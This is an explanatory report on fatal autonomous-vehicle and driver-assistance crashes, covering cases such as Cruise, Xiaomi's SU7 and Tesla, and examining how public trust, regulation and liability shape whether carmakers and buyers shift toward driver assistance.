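# After a Fatal Autonomous Vehicle Crash: Public Trust, Regulation, Liability and Whether Driver Assistance Gains

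## Full automation, partial automation and the kinds of fatal crash

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. In the cars that most people can buy, the computer steers and controls the speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Engineers call this partial automation, and carmakers sell it as driver assistance. A much smaller number of cars drive themselves within a set area and need no human driver. Companies use these driverless cars mainly as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. People have died in crashes involving both kinds of car. After such a death, the public may lose trust, regulators may intervene and courts may decide who pays. It is an open question whether these responses move buyers and carmakers away from driverless cars and towards driver assistance.

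### Who watches the road and who answers for a mistake

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving they automate. At Level 0 the car gives only warnings and momentary help, and at Level 1 it controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere at any time, but nobody has built one yet. The table covers Levels 2 to 4. Its descriptions of the driving tasks follow the wording in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, a survey brief with plainer definitions than the SAE standard.

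| Level | What the car does | What the human must do | Who answers for a mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (driver assistance) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times | The driver, in the first place | GM Super Cruise |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Take over when the car asks | Depends on the country and on who was driving at that moment | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
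| 4 (full automation) | Does all the driving within set places and conditions | Nothing | The company, in the main | Waymo's robotaxis |

Drivers must watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3. A driver using Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, may take both hands off the wheel but must still notice if the car drifts towards a barrier. The same duty applies to drivers using Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

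Level 3 has stayed rare. Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022, lets the driver look away in certain motorway conditions, and responsibility can then pass between the system and the driver within seconds. The Chinese commentator 小参 (2026), in *自动驾驶责任入法，试点城市要补哪些能力？*, describes the resulting dispute, in which the carmaker says the system had already switched off, the driver says no request to take over ever came, and the police have to decide whom to believe.

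At Level 4 there is no driver to blame, and Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on the robotaxi business, says responsibility moves from the driver to the company. The SAE scale assigns driving tasks and leaves legal blame to legislators. A draft revision of China's road traffic law, submitted to the national legislature on 25 August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for any traffic violation while the automated driving function is active. If the function is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules for cars apply. As 小参 points out, the draft deals with violations and does not make carmakers pay all the compensation for injuries.

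One company can offer both partial and full automation. Tesla sells driver assistance to private owners, and since early September 2026 its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, has carried paying passengers in Austin, Texas. A newspaper reader who learns that "a Tesla" killed someone may not know which kind of car was involved.

### Who acts after a crash

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety rules, investigates defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot make rules. State agencies control permits. The most important is the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can grant, limit or withdraw a company's right to run driverless cars in that state.

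Federal agencies also investigate crashes that are not fatal. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries. The NTSB says its investigators are working to determine the probable cause and make safety recommendations, and NHTSA's defects office has opened its own preliminary evaluation. Neither inquiry will decide legal fault, which is a matter for police and courts. NHTSA also collects companies' reports of serious crashes, but these show only that an automated vehicle was involved, not whether it was at fault.

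### Four kinds of death

The simplest case is a fatal crash caused by a driverless car. There was no human driver, so only the company or its suppliers can be blamed.

Some fatal crashes involve a driverless car that did not cause them. The *waymo 2025 incident tracker* on the website Humanoid Liability describes a collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 as the first fatal one involving a car with no human driver present. That evening, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into several stopped vehicles at Sixth and Harrison Streets, and a 27-year-old man died. One of the stopped vehicles was an empty Waymo robotaxi waiting at a red light. Police arrested the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter.

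The Dallas crash of Friday 7 August 2026 is more complicated. Dallas police told FOX 4 (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*) that a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk shortly after 11:30 p.m. when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the other vehicle, an SUV, was doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw the man about 30 feet. It also gives Waymo's account, in which the company's empty car was moving at 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet ahead. The car began to slow in case he crossed its lane and was down to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side.

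FOX 4's first report contained no view on fault. Within days police were saying that nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez and to Templeton (2026), in *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*. Alvarez relies partly on Templeton's reporting. Brad Templeton, who once advised Waymo, thinks a side contact at 5 mph probably did not kill the man. He also considers whether the car could have done better. At 24 mph a car can stop within 28 feet of braking, so a Waymo that had recognised serious danger at 150 feet could have stopped well short. But there were vehicles beside and behind it, and pedestrians often step into the far side of a road without traffic stopping for them. Templeton concludes that there was little the car could reliably have done. A jury or an angry public might still expect more of a machine with sensors on every side than traffic law requires of a human driver.

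By Templeton's count, this was the third death in a crash involving a Waymo. The other person killed was a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a slowing Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 and was then hit by a second car.

Crashes involving test cars with safety drivers are a third kind. The company intends the car to drive itself, but pays someone to watch the road and take over if it makes a mistake. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road, also in Tempe. In such a crash, the company and the safety driver can both be to blame, and the safety driver's job closely resembles that of a Level 2 driver.

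The last kind of fatal crash involves driver assistance, where a customer should have been watching the road. For example, in October 2026 a Tesla reportedly in Full Self-Driving mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a California motorway. Most readers would take the headline of Barmann's (2026) report, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, to describe a driverless car. If people classify these deaths by headline, a failure of driver assistance can reduce trust in robotaxis, and a robotaxi failure can reduce trust in driver assistance.

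### Has a driverless robotaxi ever been at fault for a death?

As of early December 2026, no police force, court or regulator in the United States or China is known to have found a driverless robotaxi at fault for someone's death. This record is much stronger evidence of safety for some companies than for others.

For Waymo, the evidence for this is decent. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. In two crashes nothing touched the Waymo, though in one of these a Waymo had stopped in a freeway lane, two drivers collided beside it, and a pickup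 truck fell off a bridge. Fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four, including the Santa Monica crash, in which the car hit a child at 6 mph after braking from 17. The descriptions are Waymo's own, which is a weakness, but companies file them with a federal agency and police reports can contradict them.

Waymo's mileage is still modest for judging deaths. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet could cover that distance without causing one partly through luck. Crashes also continue to happen. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that on 16 November 2026 a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and sent three people to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Police were still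 investigating, but early indications pointed to the speeding car.

Tesla is harder to judge. It reported no injury crashes with its robotaxis between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, but according to Understanding AI, it redacts almost everything important in its filings, including the account of what happened. That period also ended well before the Cybercab carried its first paying passenger.

Police in China can find a driverless car at fault for a crash. On 1 June 2026 a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Pony.ai changed lanes in Beijing, braked suddenly and was hit from behind. Traffic police held it wholly responsible, according to 快科技's *小马智行无人车撞车后直接驶离* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The most serious known Chinese case came on 6 December 2025, when a robotaxi run by Hello, a bike-sharing company, struck two pedestrians in the city of Zhuzhou and trapped one underneath. Both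 went into intensive care, as Ngo (2025) reported in *China’s first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*. Police had published no fault finding when Zhou and Lin wrote about the crash soon afterwards in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. *Incident 1538* (2026), an entry that volunteers compiled for the AI Incident Database in June 2026, mentions technical tests of the vehicle and a continuing suspension of the service, but no death.

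Still, a lack of reported crashes in China proves little. The government publishes no crash data, and Berkeley professor Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about automated vehicles crashing. Baidu, whose Apollo Go is one of the largest services in the world, does not supply the missing data. Its chief executive told a business summit in November 2026 that robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers, and the company reports a total of more than 390 million km driven, but the account in Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record ...* (2026) includes no crash figures with either number.

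Researchers cannot directly study how the public reacts when a driverless car kills someone through its own fault, because no such crash has happened. The evidence has to come from related cases (the Uber test car, deaths with driver assistance, and crashes in which a robotaxi injured someone or was merely present) and from experiments with invented crashes.

### From a crash to the car market

According to the usual argument, driver assistance benefits from a fatal driverless crash because the crash makes people distrust driverless cars. That distrust pushes regulators to tighten rules, and juries and insurers to make the company pay more for its mistakes. Driverless cars then become scarcer or more expensive, and the money and customers go to driver assistance.

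The first step in the argument, that a fatal crash reduces trust, has some support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, remarks that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence. But each of the next three steps could fail. The distrust must spare driver assistance rather than spread to anything that steers itself, and it must last long enough to change rules or costs. People who avoid robotaxis must then choose driver assistance over an ordinary taxi or the car they already own. If, purely for illustration, each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 24 per cent of the time.

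The last step is weaker than it looks because private buyers could not yet purchase a fully automated car, as the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety noted in April 2026. They were not choosing between full automation and driver assistance, so halting a city's robotaxis would not directly increase subscriptions to a driver-assistance system such as Super Cruise. Any gain would have to come more slowly, through what carmakers decide to develop and what buyers later feel comfortable paying for.

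Driver assistance could also gain without any public distrust, because regulators can act on their own judgment. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived. The California DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road after the company left the dragging out of its account. Templeton blames Cruise's later closure on that conduct, since the company was not at fault for the first impact. Liability rules could also favor driver assistance. If a law like the Chinese draft makes the manufacturer liable whenever the system is driving, a cautious carmaker has a reason to stay at Level 2, where the customer is liable, even if the public is comfortable with robotaxis. But driver assistance won't gain if the new rules restrict it too,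 or if the carmakers that leave full automation spend the money on something else.

There are three competing views of how a fatal autonomous vehicle crash affects driver assistance. The first is that driver assistance gains, because people and companies who have lost faith in driverless cars still want automation and prefer a version with a human in charge. The second is that driver assistance suffers too, because the public does not clearly distinguish it from full automation. The third is that the damage is brief and limited to one company, so the rest of the industry, driverless or not, carries on much as before.

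## The view that distrust of driverless cars helps driver assistance

The case for substitution starts from the idea that people who lose trust in robotaxis after a fatal crash still find driving in heavy traffic tiring and want help with it. They would feel safer if a human stayed in charge. Carmakers are happy to sell them driver assistance, partly because the driver remains the first to answer for a mistake. Investors also prefer a product that already earns money to one that may earn some in the 2030s.

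### Who makes the argument

Autobody News' *Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars, Supportive of ADAS Features* summarises a survey by the American motor club AAA, in which 78% of drivers called better safety systems a top priority for carmakers. Only 13% said the same of self-driving cars, down from 18% in 2022, and 60% were afraid to ride in one. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, concluded that "most drivers want automakers to focus on advanced safety technology".

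This is weaker evidence of demand for Level 2 than it seems. Drivers asked for automatic emergency braking (64%), automatic emergency braking in reverse (62%) and lane keeping (59%). Emergency braking acts only briefly and lane keeping only steers, so a driver could want all three features and have no interest in a system like GM's Super Cruise. Growing distrust also does not easily explain the falling interest in self-driving cars, since the share of drivers who trusted them rose from 9% in 2023 to 13% in 2024.

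Carmakers say that drivers want to keep some control. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told investors in December 2024 that "people love to drive their own vehicles but not in every situation", according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. On that account, buyers want a car that handles the dull parts of a journey and lets them drive the rest.

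By contrast, Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, expects buyers to pay more readily once they can stop watching the road, because the system doesn't free up any of their time until then (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*). If he is right, buyers tolerate supervising the car because they can't yet buy a better system. After a crash, they might be willing to wait longer for one, but they still wouldn't like supervising.

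The financial part of the argument is the strongest. Robotaxi companies must buy, clean and repair their cars and employ people to help when the cars get stuck, whereas a driver-assistance system goes into a car that the customer is paying for anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 GM expected its Super Cruise system to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years.

In *What is the true value of partial automation systems?*, Girling contrasts the bad press of robotaxis with a forecast that the world market for driver-assistance technology (ADAS) will reach $125.4 billion by 2029, more than twice its 2024 value. He adds that driver assistance is a much easier technical problem than robotaxis. But ADAS also includes emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, so the forecast may be a poor guide to the market for Level 2 systems.

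The preference AAA describes and the business the carmakers describe don't show that a crash moves anyone from driverless cars to driver assistance. Supporters of substitution need a real case to show that, and the best one is Cruise.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016, and in June 2022 Cruise began charging for rides in driverless cars. In August 2023, before the crash, a state commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. The California DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit but instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

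The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed the crash and its aftermath in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light paused in the road. The driver of a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her. Police judged the Nissan's driver "most at fault".

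Up to this point Cruise had a good defence, but after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before its final stop. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, which made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise also disclosed a mapping error that kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. The woman survived with serious injuries.

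The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct this. They showed journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. A press statement shortly before 1 a.m. did not mention that the car had dragged her, which its writers did not yet know. At 3:45 a.m. a director of engineering messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it, but Cruise never corrected what it had told the press.

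More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV later that day, but nobody mentioned it in those meetings. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The DMV, however, says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. A forensic check could not determine which version Cruise had played.

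Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. This finding deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Its finding about how many people knew is more reliable, since it damages the client and rests largely on messages written at the time.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless public service, but left the company free to test with safety drivers. In its order on the testing permit, the California DMV (2023) said it acted because the car's behavior suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash, and because Cruise's silence had hindered the department's work. In a public notice, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department also cited misrepresentation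 of safety information.

Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless cars across the United States to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Its chief executive resigned, and it later dismissed nine senior people and laid off a quarter of its workforce. It never regained its driverless permits in California.

### GM leaves the robotaxi business

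For more than a year, GM's executives said Cruise would return. GM gave it another $850 million in June 2024, and by the end of the year Cruise's cars were driving in Dallas and Houston with safety drivers. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and merge Cruise's engineers with its own to build on Super Cruise. GM's shares rose 2.7% in late trading, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

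GM completed its takeover of Cruise in February 2025. Claims Journal's *GM Takes Full Control of Cruise in Autonomous Personal Vehicle Shift* (2025) describes how GM cut half of Cruise's staff, nearly 1,000 people, and assigned the rest to work with GM's engineers on bringing Super Cruise to city streets. This is close to what the substitution argument predicts, since the company left the robotaxi business after a robotaxi hurt someone, and some of its engineers moved to driver assistance.

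GM had been spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise and expected to save more than half of that, so less than half could have gone to driver assistance.

GM's later actions also weaken the view that it chose human control. Even its December 2024 announcement described driver assistance as "a path to fully autonomous personal vehicles". Claims Journal's *GM Plans Renewed Driverless-Car Push After Cruise Debacle* (2025) reports that by August 2025 GM was trying to rehire former Cruise employees to build a private car that could eventually drive with nobody at the wheel. GM has since rehired some of them. Stocktwits' *GM Stock Climbs As Former Cruise Team Reportedly Returns* reports that Rashed Haq, GM's vice president for autonomous vehicles, confirmed the aim of full automation for private owners and ruled out a return to ride-hailing.

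GM plans to offer a system that lets drivers look away from the road on motorways, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ as early as 2028. At an event in New York on 21 October 2026, the company added some of its best-selling petrol SUVs and pickups to the plan but gave no dates for them, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving ...* (2026). *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (Chilton, 2026) reports that GM also hopes its cars will one day run errands with nobody inside.

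These are still plans, and GM has historically been weak at carrying out its plans, according to Paul Waatti of the research firm AutoPacific (Feder, 2026, *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future*). For now, GM's customers can buy only the version they must supervise, and GM expects about $400 million in revenue from it in 2026. So driver assistance did gain from the retreat, but GM treats it as a step toward a driverless car it can sell to private buyers.

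### Did the crash cause the retreat?

GM gave other reasons. Barra cited the time and expense of building up a robotaxi business in an increasingly competitive market. Paul Jacobson, the finance chief, said the business would need much more capital than the $10 billion GM had already invested. GM had talked to outside investors and found some interest, but not enough to change its mind. The announcement did not mention the crash.

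GM's silence about the crash proves little, since a carmaker would not want to remind customers that one of its vehicles dragged a woman along a street. The crash could also have contributed to the reasons GM did give. It took Cruise's driverless cars off the road for over a year, so the company earned almost nothing while its costs continued and Waymo expanded into new cities. Mathews (2024) argues in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that Cruise "never quite recovered".

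Yet the robotaxi business looked doubtful even without a crash. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet and brought in revenue, but that a real contribution to GM's profits was "way out there". Cruise was also beginning to recover when GM stopped funding it. If GM had been reacting mainly to the crash, it would more likely have left in late 2023, when Cruise had just lost its permits and press coverage was at its worst.

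Even if the crash was decisive, it would be imperfect evidence about fatal crashes, because the woman lived. A death might have brought a harsher reaction, or a milder one if the company had told regulators everything and its car had stayed where it stopped.

The information Cruise left out contributed heavily to its suspension. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". That slightly overstates it, because the DMV would still have objected to the car's behavior if Cruise had described the dragging in full at the first meeting. But the department had settled for a smaller fleet in August after a run of incidents, and it might well have accepted something similar in October if Cruise had been candid. The order applied only to Cruise, as KQED reported, and Waymo kept operating in the same city. A general loss of faith in driverless cars would probably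 have affected both companies.

The Cruise case therefore offers little support for the claim about public distrust. A regulator stopped Cruise from operating, and GM's management decided that the business cost too much. Neither decision required car buyers to change their minds, and there is no sign that anyone bought Super Cruise out of fear of robotaxis.

### Ford and Argo AI

Ford had made much the same shift two years before GM, without a fatal crash prompting it. Argo AI was developing driverless technology for Ford and Volkswagen, which each owned about 39% of the company. When Ford first invested, it planned to introduce Level 4 cars by 2021, according to Electrek. Ford missed that target, and Argo failed to attract new investors. On 26 October 2022, Ford announced that Argo would close and wrote off $2.7 billion.

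Ford's executives gave reasons similar to those GM's executives would later give. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself, according to *Ford posts loss, takes sharp turn away from automated driving*. Doug Field, its head of technology, said that building a robotaxi for dense cities was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Raymunt, 2022).

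Ford planned to spend the money on systems that the Associated Press (2022) described as requiring a human to monitor them, and on Level 3 systems. Farley called both "mission critical", and Ford planned to hire Argo engineers to work on them, according to Autocar. Ford kept funding Argo for four years after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, so her death is a poor explanation for Argo's closure.

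Argo shows that a carmaker can abandon robotaxis for driver assistance because of cost alone, but not that GM did so. GM knew Ford's reasons in October 2022 and kept funding Cruise, so something must have changed its mind by December 2024. That could have been the crash, Waymo's growth or two more years of losses, and the crash made the other two worse for Cruise. Two companies are too few to separate the causes, but most likely the poor economics of robotaxis would have pushed GM out eventually and the crash made it leave sooner.

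Both companies also sold millions of ordinary cars and already offered hands-free driving in some of them, so driver assistance was an obvious area for their engineers to move to. Uber did not make cars and had no driver-assistance product to turn to when it sold its self-driving business, two years after its test car killed Herzberg. Waymo, which now runs the largest American robotaxi service, does not sell cars to the public either. If one of its vehicles were at fault for a death, Waymo could not switch to driver assistance as GM did, and any gain for driver assistance would have to come from carmakers that changed their plans because of another company's crash.

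## The view that a death damages trust in driver assistance as well

Carmakers can profit from another company's robotaxi crash only if their customers see driver assistance as different from driverless technology. According to the spillover argument, many customers don't, partly because names such as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving suggest that the car needs no driver. A death caused by a driverless car could then make them wary of the driver assistance in their own car or one they were about to buy.

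People also die in crashes involving driver assistance. A single crash in China in March 2025 killed three people, the same number that Templeton counted in all crashes involving a Waymo by August 2026. Much of the difference is because driver assistance is in far more cars. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) reports that about 61 million cars in China had Level 2 systems by August 2026. Even a very safe system would be involved in many deaths on that scale. If the public holds those deaths against automation in general, much of the bad news comes from driver assistance itself.

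The Chinese crash is the strongest evidence for this view. Because it involved driver assistance, it shows directly how such a death affects driver assistance, but it is only indirect evidence of the effect a robotaxi death would have.

### The Xiaomi crash of 29 March 2025

The SU7 was the first car from Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for smartphones, and nearly 186,000 were sold in its first year. On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students were travelling in one on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that manages speed, lane changes and ramps. She had switched it on less than 20 minutes earlier, according to Fortune (2025), and it had since warned her that her hands were off the wheel.

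Roadworks ahead had diverted traffic into an oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when, at 10:44:24 p.m., the system warned of an obstacle and began to brake. According to Xiaomi's data, as reported by Carscoops, the driver took over one second after the warning, steered 22 degrees to the left and applied 31% of full brake pressure, increasing to 38% a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire, and all three students died.

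The driver had two or three seconds to respond. TechNode (2025) compared this with the ten seconds Chinese government guidelines suggested for a handover, and with an average response time of 2.3 seconds to an imminent alert. A driver at Level 2 shouldn't need the alert, but this driver apparently trusted the car too much. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that, according to her mother, the driver had called the system "convenient and safe" and said the technology was proven.

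The car's automatic emergency braking did not help either. Xiaomi said the system could brake for other vehicles but did not respond to barriers, guardrails or traffic cones. Engineers told KrASIA that many carmakers' systems had the same weakness, and that some of the people who build such systems avoid using them at night. If the engineers are right, buyers had good reason to distrust Xiaomi's rivals too.

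Coverage of the crash blurred the distinction between driver assistance and autonomous driving. An AFP report carried by Space Daily (2025) said the car had been in "autonomous mode". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, called the feature "an autonomous driving mode" in its AI incident monitor entry, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025). These labels show how the crash was described to the public, but not how car buyers interpreted it.

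### What happened to orders

Orders for the SU7 fell from 83,400 in March to 35,600 in April, a drop of 57%, according to Citi Research figures in Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). The fall looks larger than it was because March included the car's best week for orders until then, but April was also a third below February, which is normally slow. TimesLIVE's *Xiaomi's new EV orders slump in China as consumer backlash grows* (2025) reported that the slump continued in May, with about 13,500 orders in the first two weeks.

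Xiaomi had other troubles that spring. Customers complained about misleading delivery estimates, and nearly 400 owners of an expensive version of the car wanted refunds because its carbon-fibre hood lacked the air ducts they had expected. The hood dispute made headlines in May, so it probably explains little of the fall in April. Deutsche Bank listed the crash as one of several causes, and the timing of the crash makes it the most likely main cause.

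The share price is a poorer guide. Xiaomi's shares fell 21% on 7 April, but American tariffs were dragging down the whole Hong Kong market that day. By mid-May the shares were still up about 45% for the year.

The fall in orders shows that a death in a car with driver assistance can drive customers away from its maker, but not that those customers turned against driver assistance. They may have worried about the fire, or about door handles that can stop working when an electric car loses power, a danger that Chinese regulators also took up after the crash. In October 2025 another SU7 crashed fatally in Chengdu, and Xiaomi's shares closed 5.7% lower even though the authorities suspected that the driver was drunk, according to Caixin Global (2025). Investors seem to have reacted at least partly to the brand.

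Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026) cites government figures showing that the share of new cars in China with Level 2 systems rose from 16.2% in 2020 to 64.9% in 2025, and had reached 70.5% by July 2026. A wider loss of trust in driver assistance should have had the opposite effect across the market.

However, carmakers decide what to install. In February 2025 BYD, China's largest carmaker, made its system standard on every model costing more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so a customer who distrusted it would have got it anyway. Figures on use are therefore a better guide to trust, and they are less favourable. Zhang Xiaoyu, an executive at the carmaker Changan, put the installation rate of navigation assistance for city streets at 20.9% and its use below 6.3%. In a survey by the brokerage Soochow Securities, 31% of owners used the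 city feature often and 20% said they were afraid to use it.

By contrast, Huawei, which supplies driver assistance to several carmakers, counted 97.5% of its users as active in the first half of 2026. But a customer can count as active without using the system on difficult roads, and people who choose a car for Huawei's technology are likely to be enthusiasts. Without matching figures from before March 2025, neither set of numbers shows whether the crash made drivers use their systems less. Drivers may have distrusted city navigation from the start, since it has to cope with cyclists, roadworks and rain.

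### Did China tighten driver assistance and open the way to higher levels?

On 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to CarSifu's *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Carmakers also had to stop testing and improving these systems through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that they had to test each update sufficiently and get permission before sending it out.

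Some of this predated the crash. The ministry had introduced the rules on updates in February and described the April meeting as a clarification, as Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* reports. The police also relied on existing law when they warned that false claims about assisted driving could bring fines of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement. The crash probably made officials enforce the rules more strictly and speak more bluntly about advertising.

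The mandatory Level 2 standard has a similar history. The ministry announced it on 2 July 2026, but Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) dates the start of the work to 2024. From 1 January 2027, new models must meet the standard to be approved for sale. Cars must monitor their drivers, record data for investigators and lock the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated misuse. Navigation systems may not change lanes across a solid line. The standard also makes the driver responsible at all times. In several respects it is stricter than UN Regulation 171, the international rule for such systems.

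Meanwhile, on 15 December 2025, the ministry approved the first Level 3 cars for public roads, two electric saloons, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. According to Wu (2025), in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, they may drive themselves only in congested traffic on certain motorways and urban expressways in Beijing and Chongqing, and may not change lanes. The Changan is limited to 50 km/h, according to China Daily's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025). Neither car could legally have driven itself in the conditions of the Tongling crash that killed the students, where the SU7 was travelling at more than 100 km/h on an open road.

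China tightened its rules for driver assistance while admitting Level 3, but Level 3 is barely in use so far. The Beijing government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) records that the first plates went to three cars. A second round of pilots was under way in October 2026, according to *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD announced the permit on 2 December 2026, but that a senior executive expects commercial use only in 2028.

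The government has also been strict with the higher levels. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 will replace a voluntary one on 1 July 2027. The law firm Sidley's briefing *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) adds that Beijing and some other cities had pulled back from allowing unrestricted autonomous driving. The government seems more likely to be writing rules for every level in turn than to have lost faith in human supervision after Tongling.

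Chinese officials seem to treat the levels of automation separately. The ministry issued its Level 3 permits only nine days after the Hello robotaxi crash in Zhuzhou. The applications had presumably been in progress for months, so the timing is modest evidence against the idea that a driverless crash makes regulators pull back from all automation.

### Deaths in Teslas

The death of a 71-year-old pedestrian in Vallejo, California, shows how hard it is to interpret crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. He was trying to cross Interstate 80 at about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026 when a Tesla hit him at 70 mph. The 26-year-old driver stayed at the scene and said Full Self-Driving had been on. Barmann reports that, according to the California Highway Patrol, video from the car showed it braking and steering left to avoid the man. At least one other vehicle then hit him and did not stay.

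A human driver might well have hit him too. It is also unclear from the police account whether the driver or the software braked. Officers did not cite the driver at the scene, but prosecutors could still charge him if investigators find him responsible.

Two earlier deaths look worse for the technology. Both happened in October 2025 but became public only at the end of August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In each case, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped completely in a live motorway lane with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both crashes. On 6 October, a lorry clipped the first car on Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, a Ford pickup hit the other car from behind in Mesa, Arizona, killing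 its driver.

Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator knows why the cars stopped. Tesla blacked out the account of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. The system may have stopped as intended because a driver fell ill or fell asleep, or the software may have braked without a reason. Owners who read about the crashes have to guess whether their own cars could do the same, and that uncertainty can spread distrust beyond the cars involved.

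### The dispute over European approval

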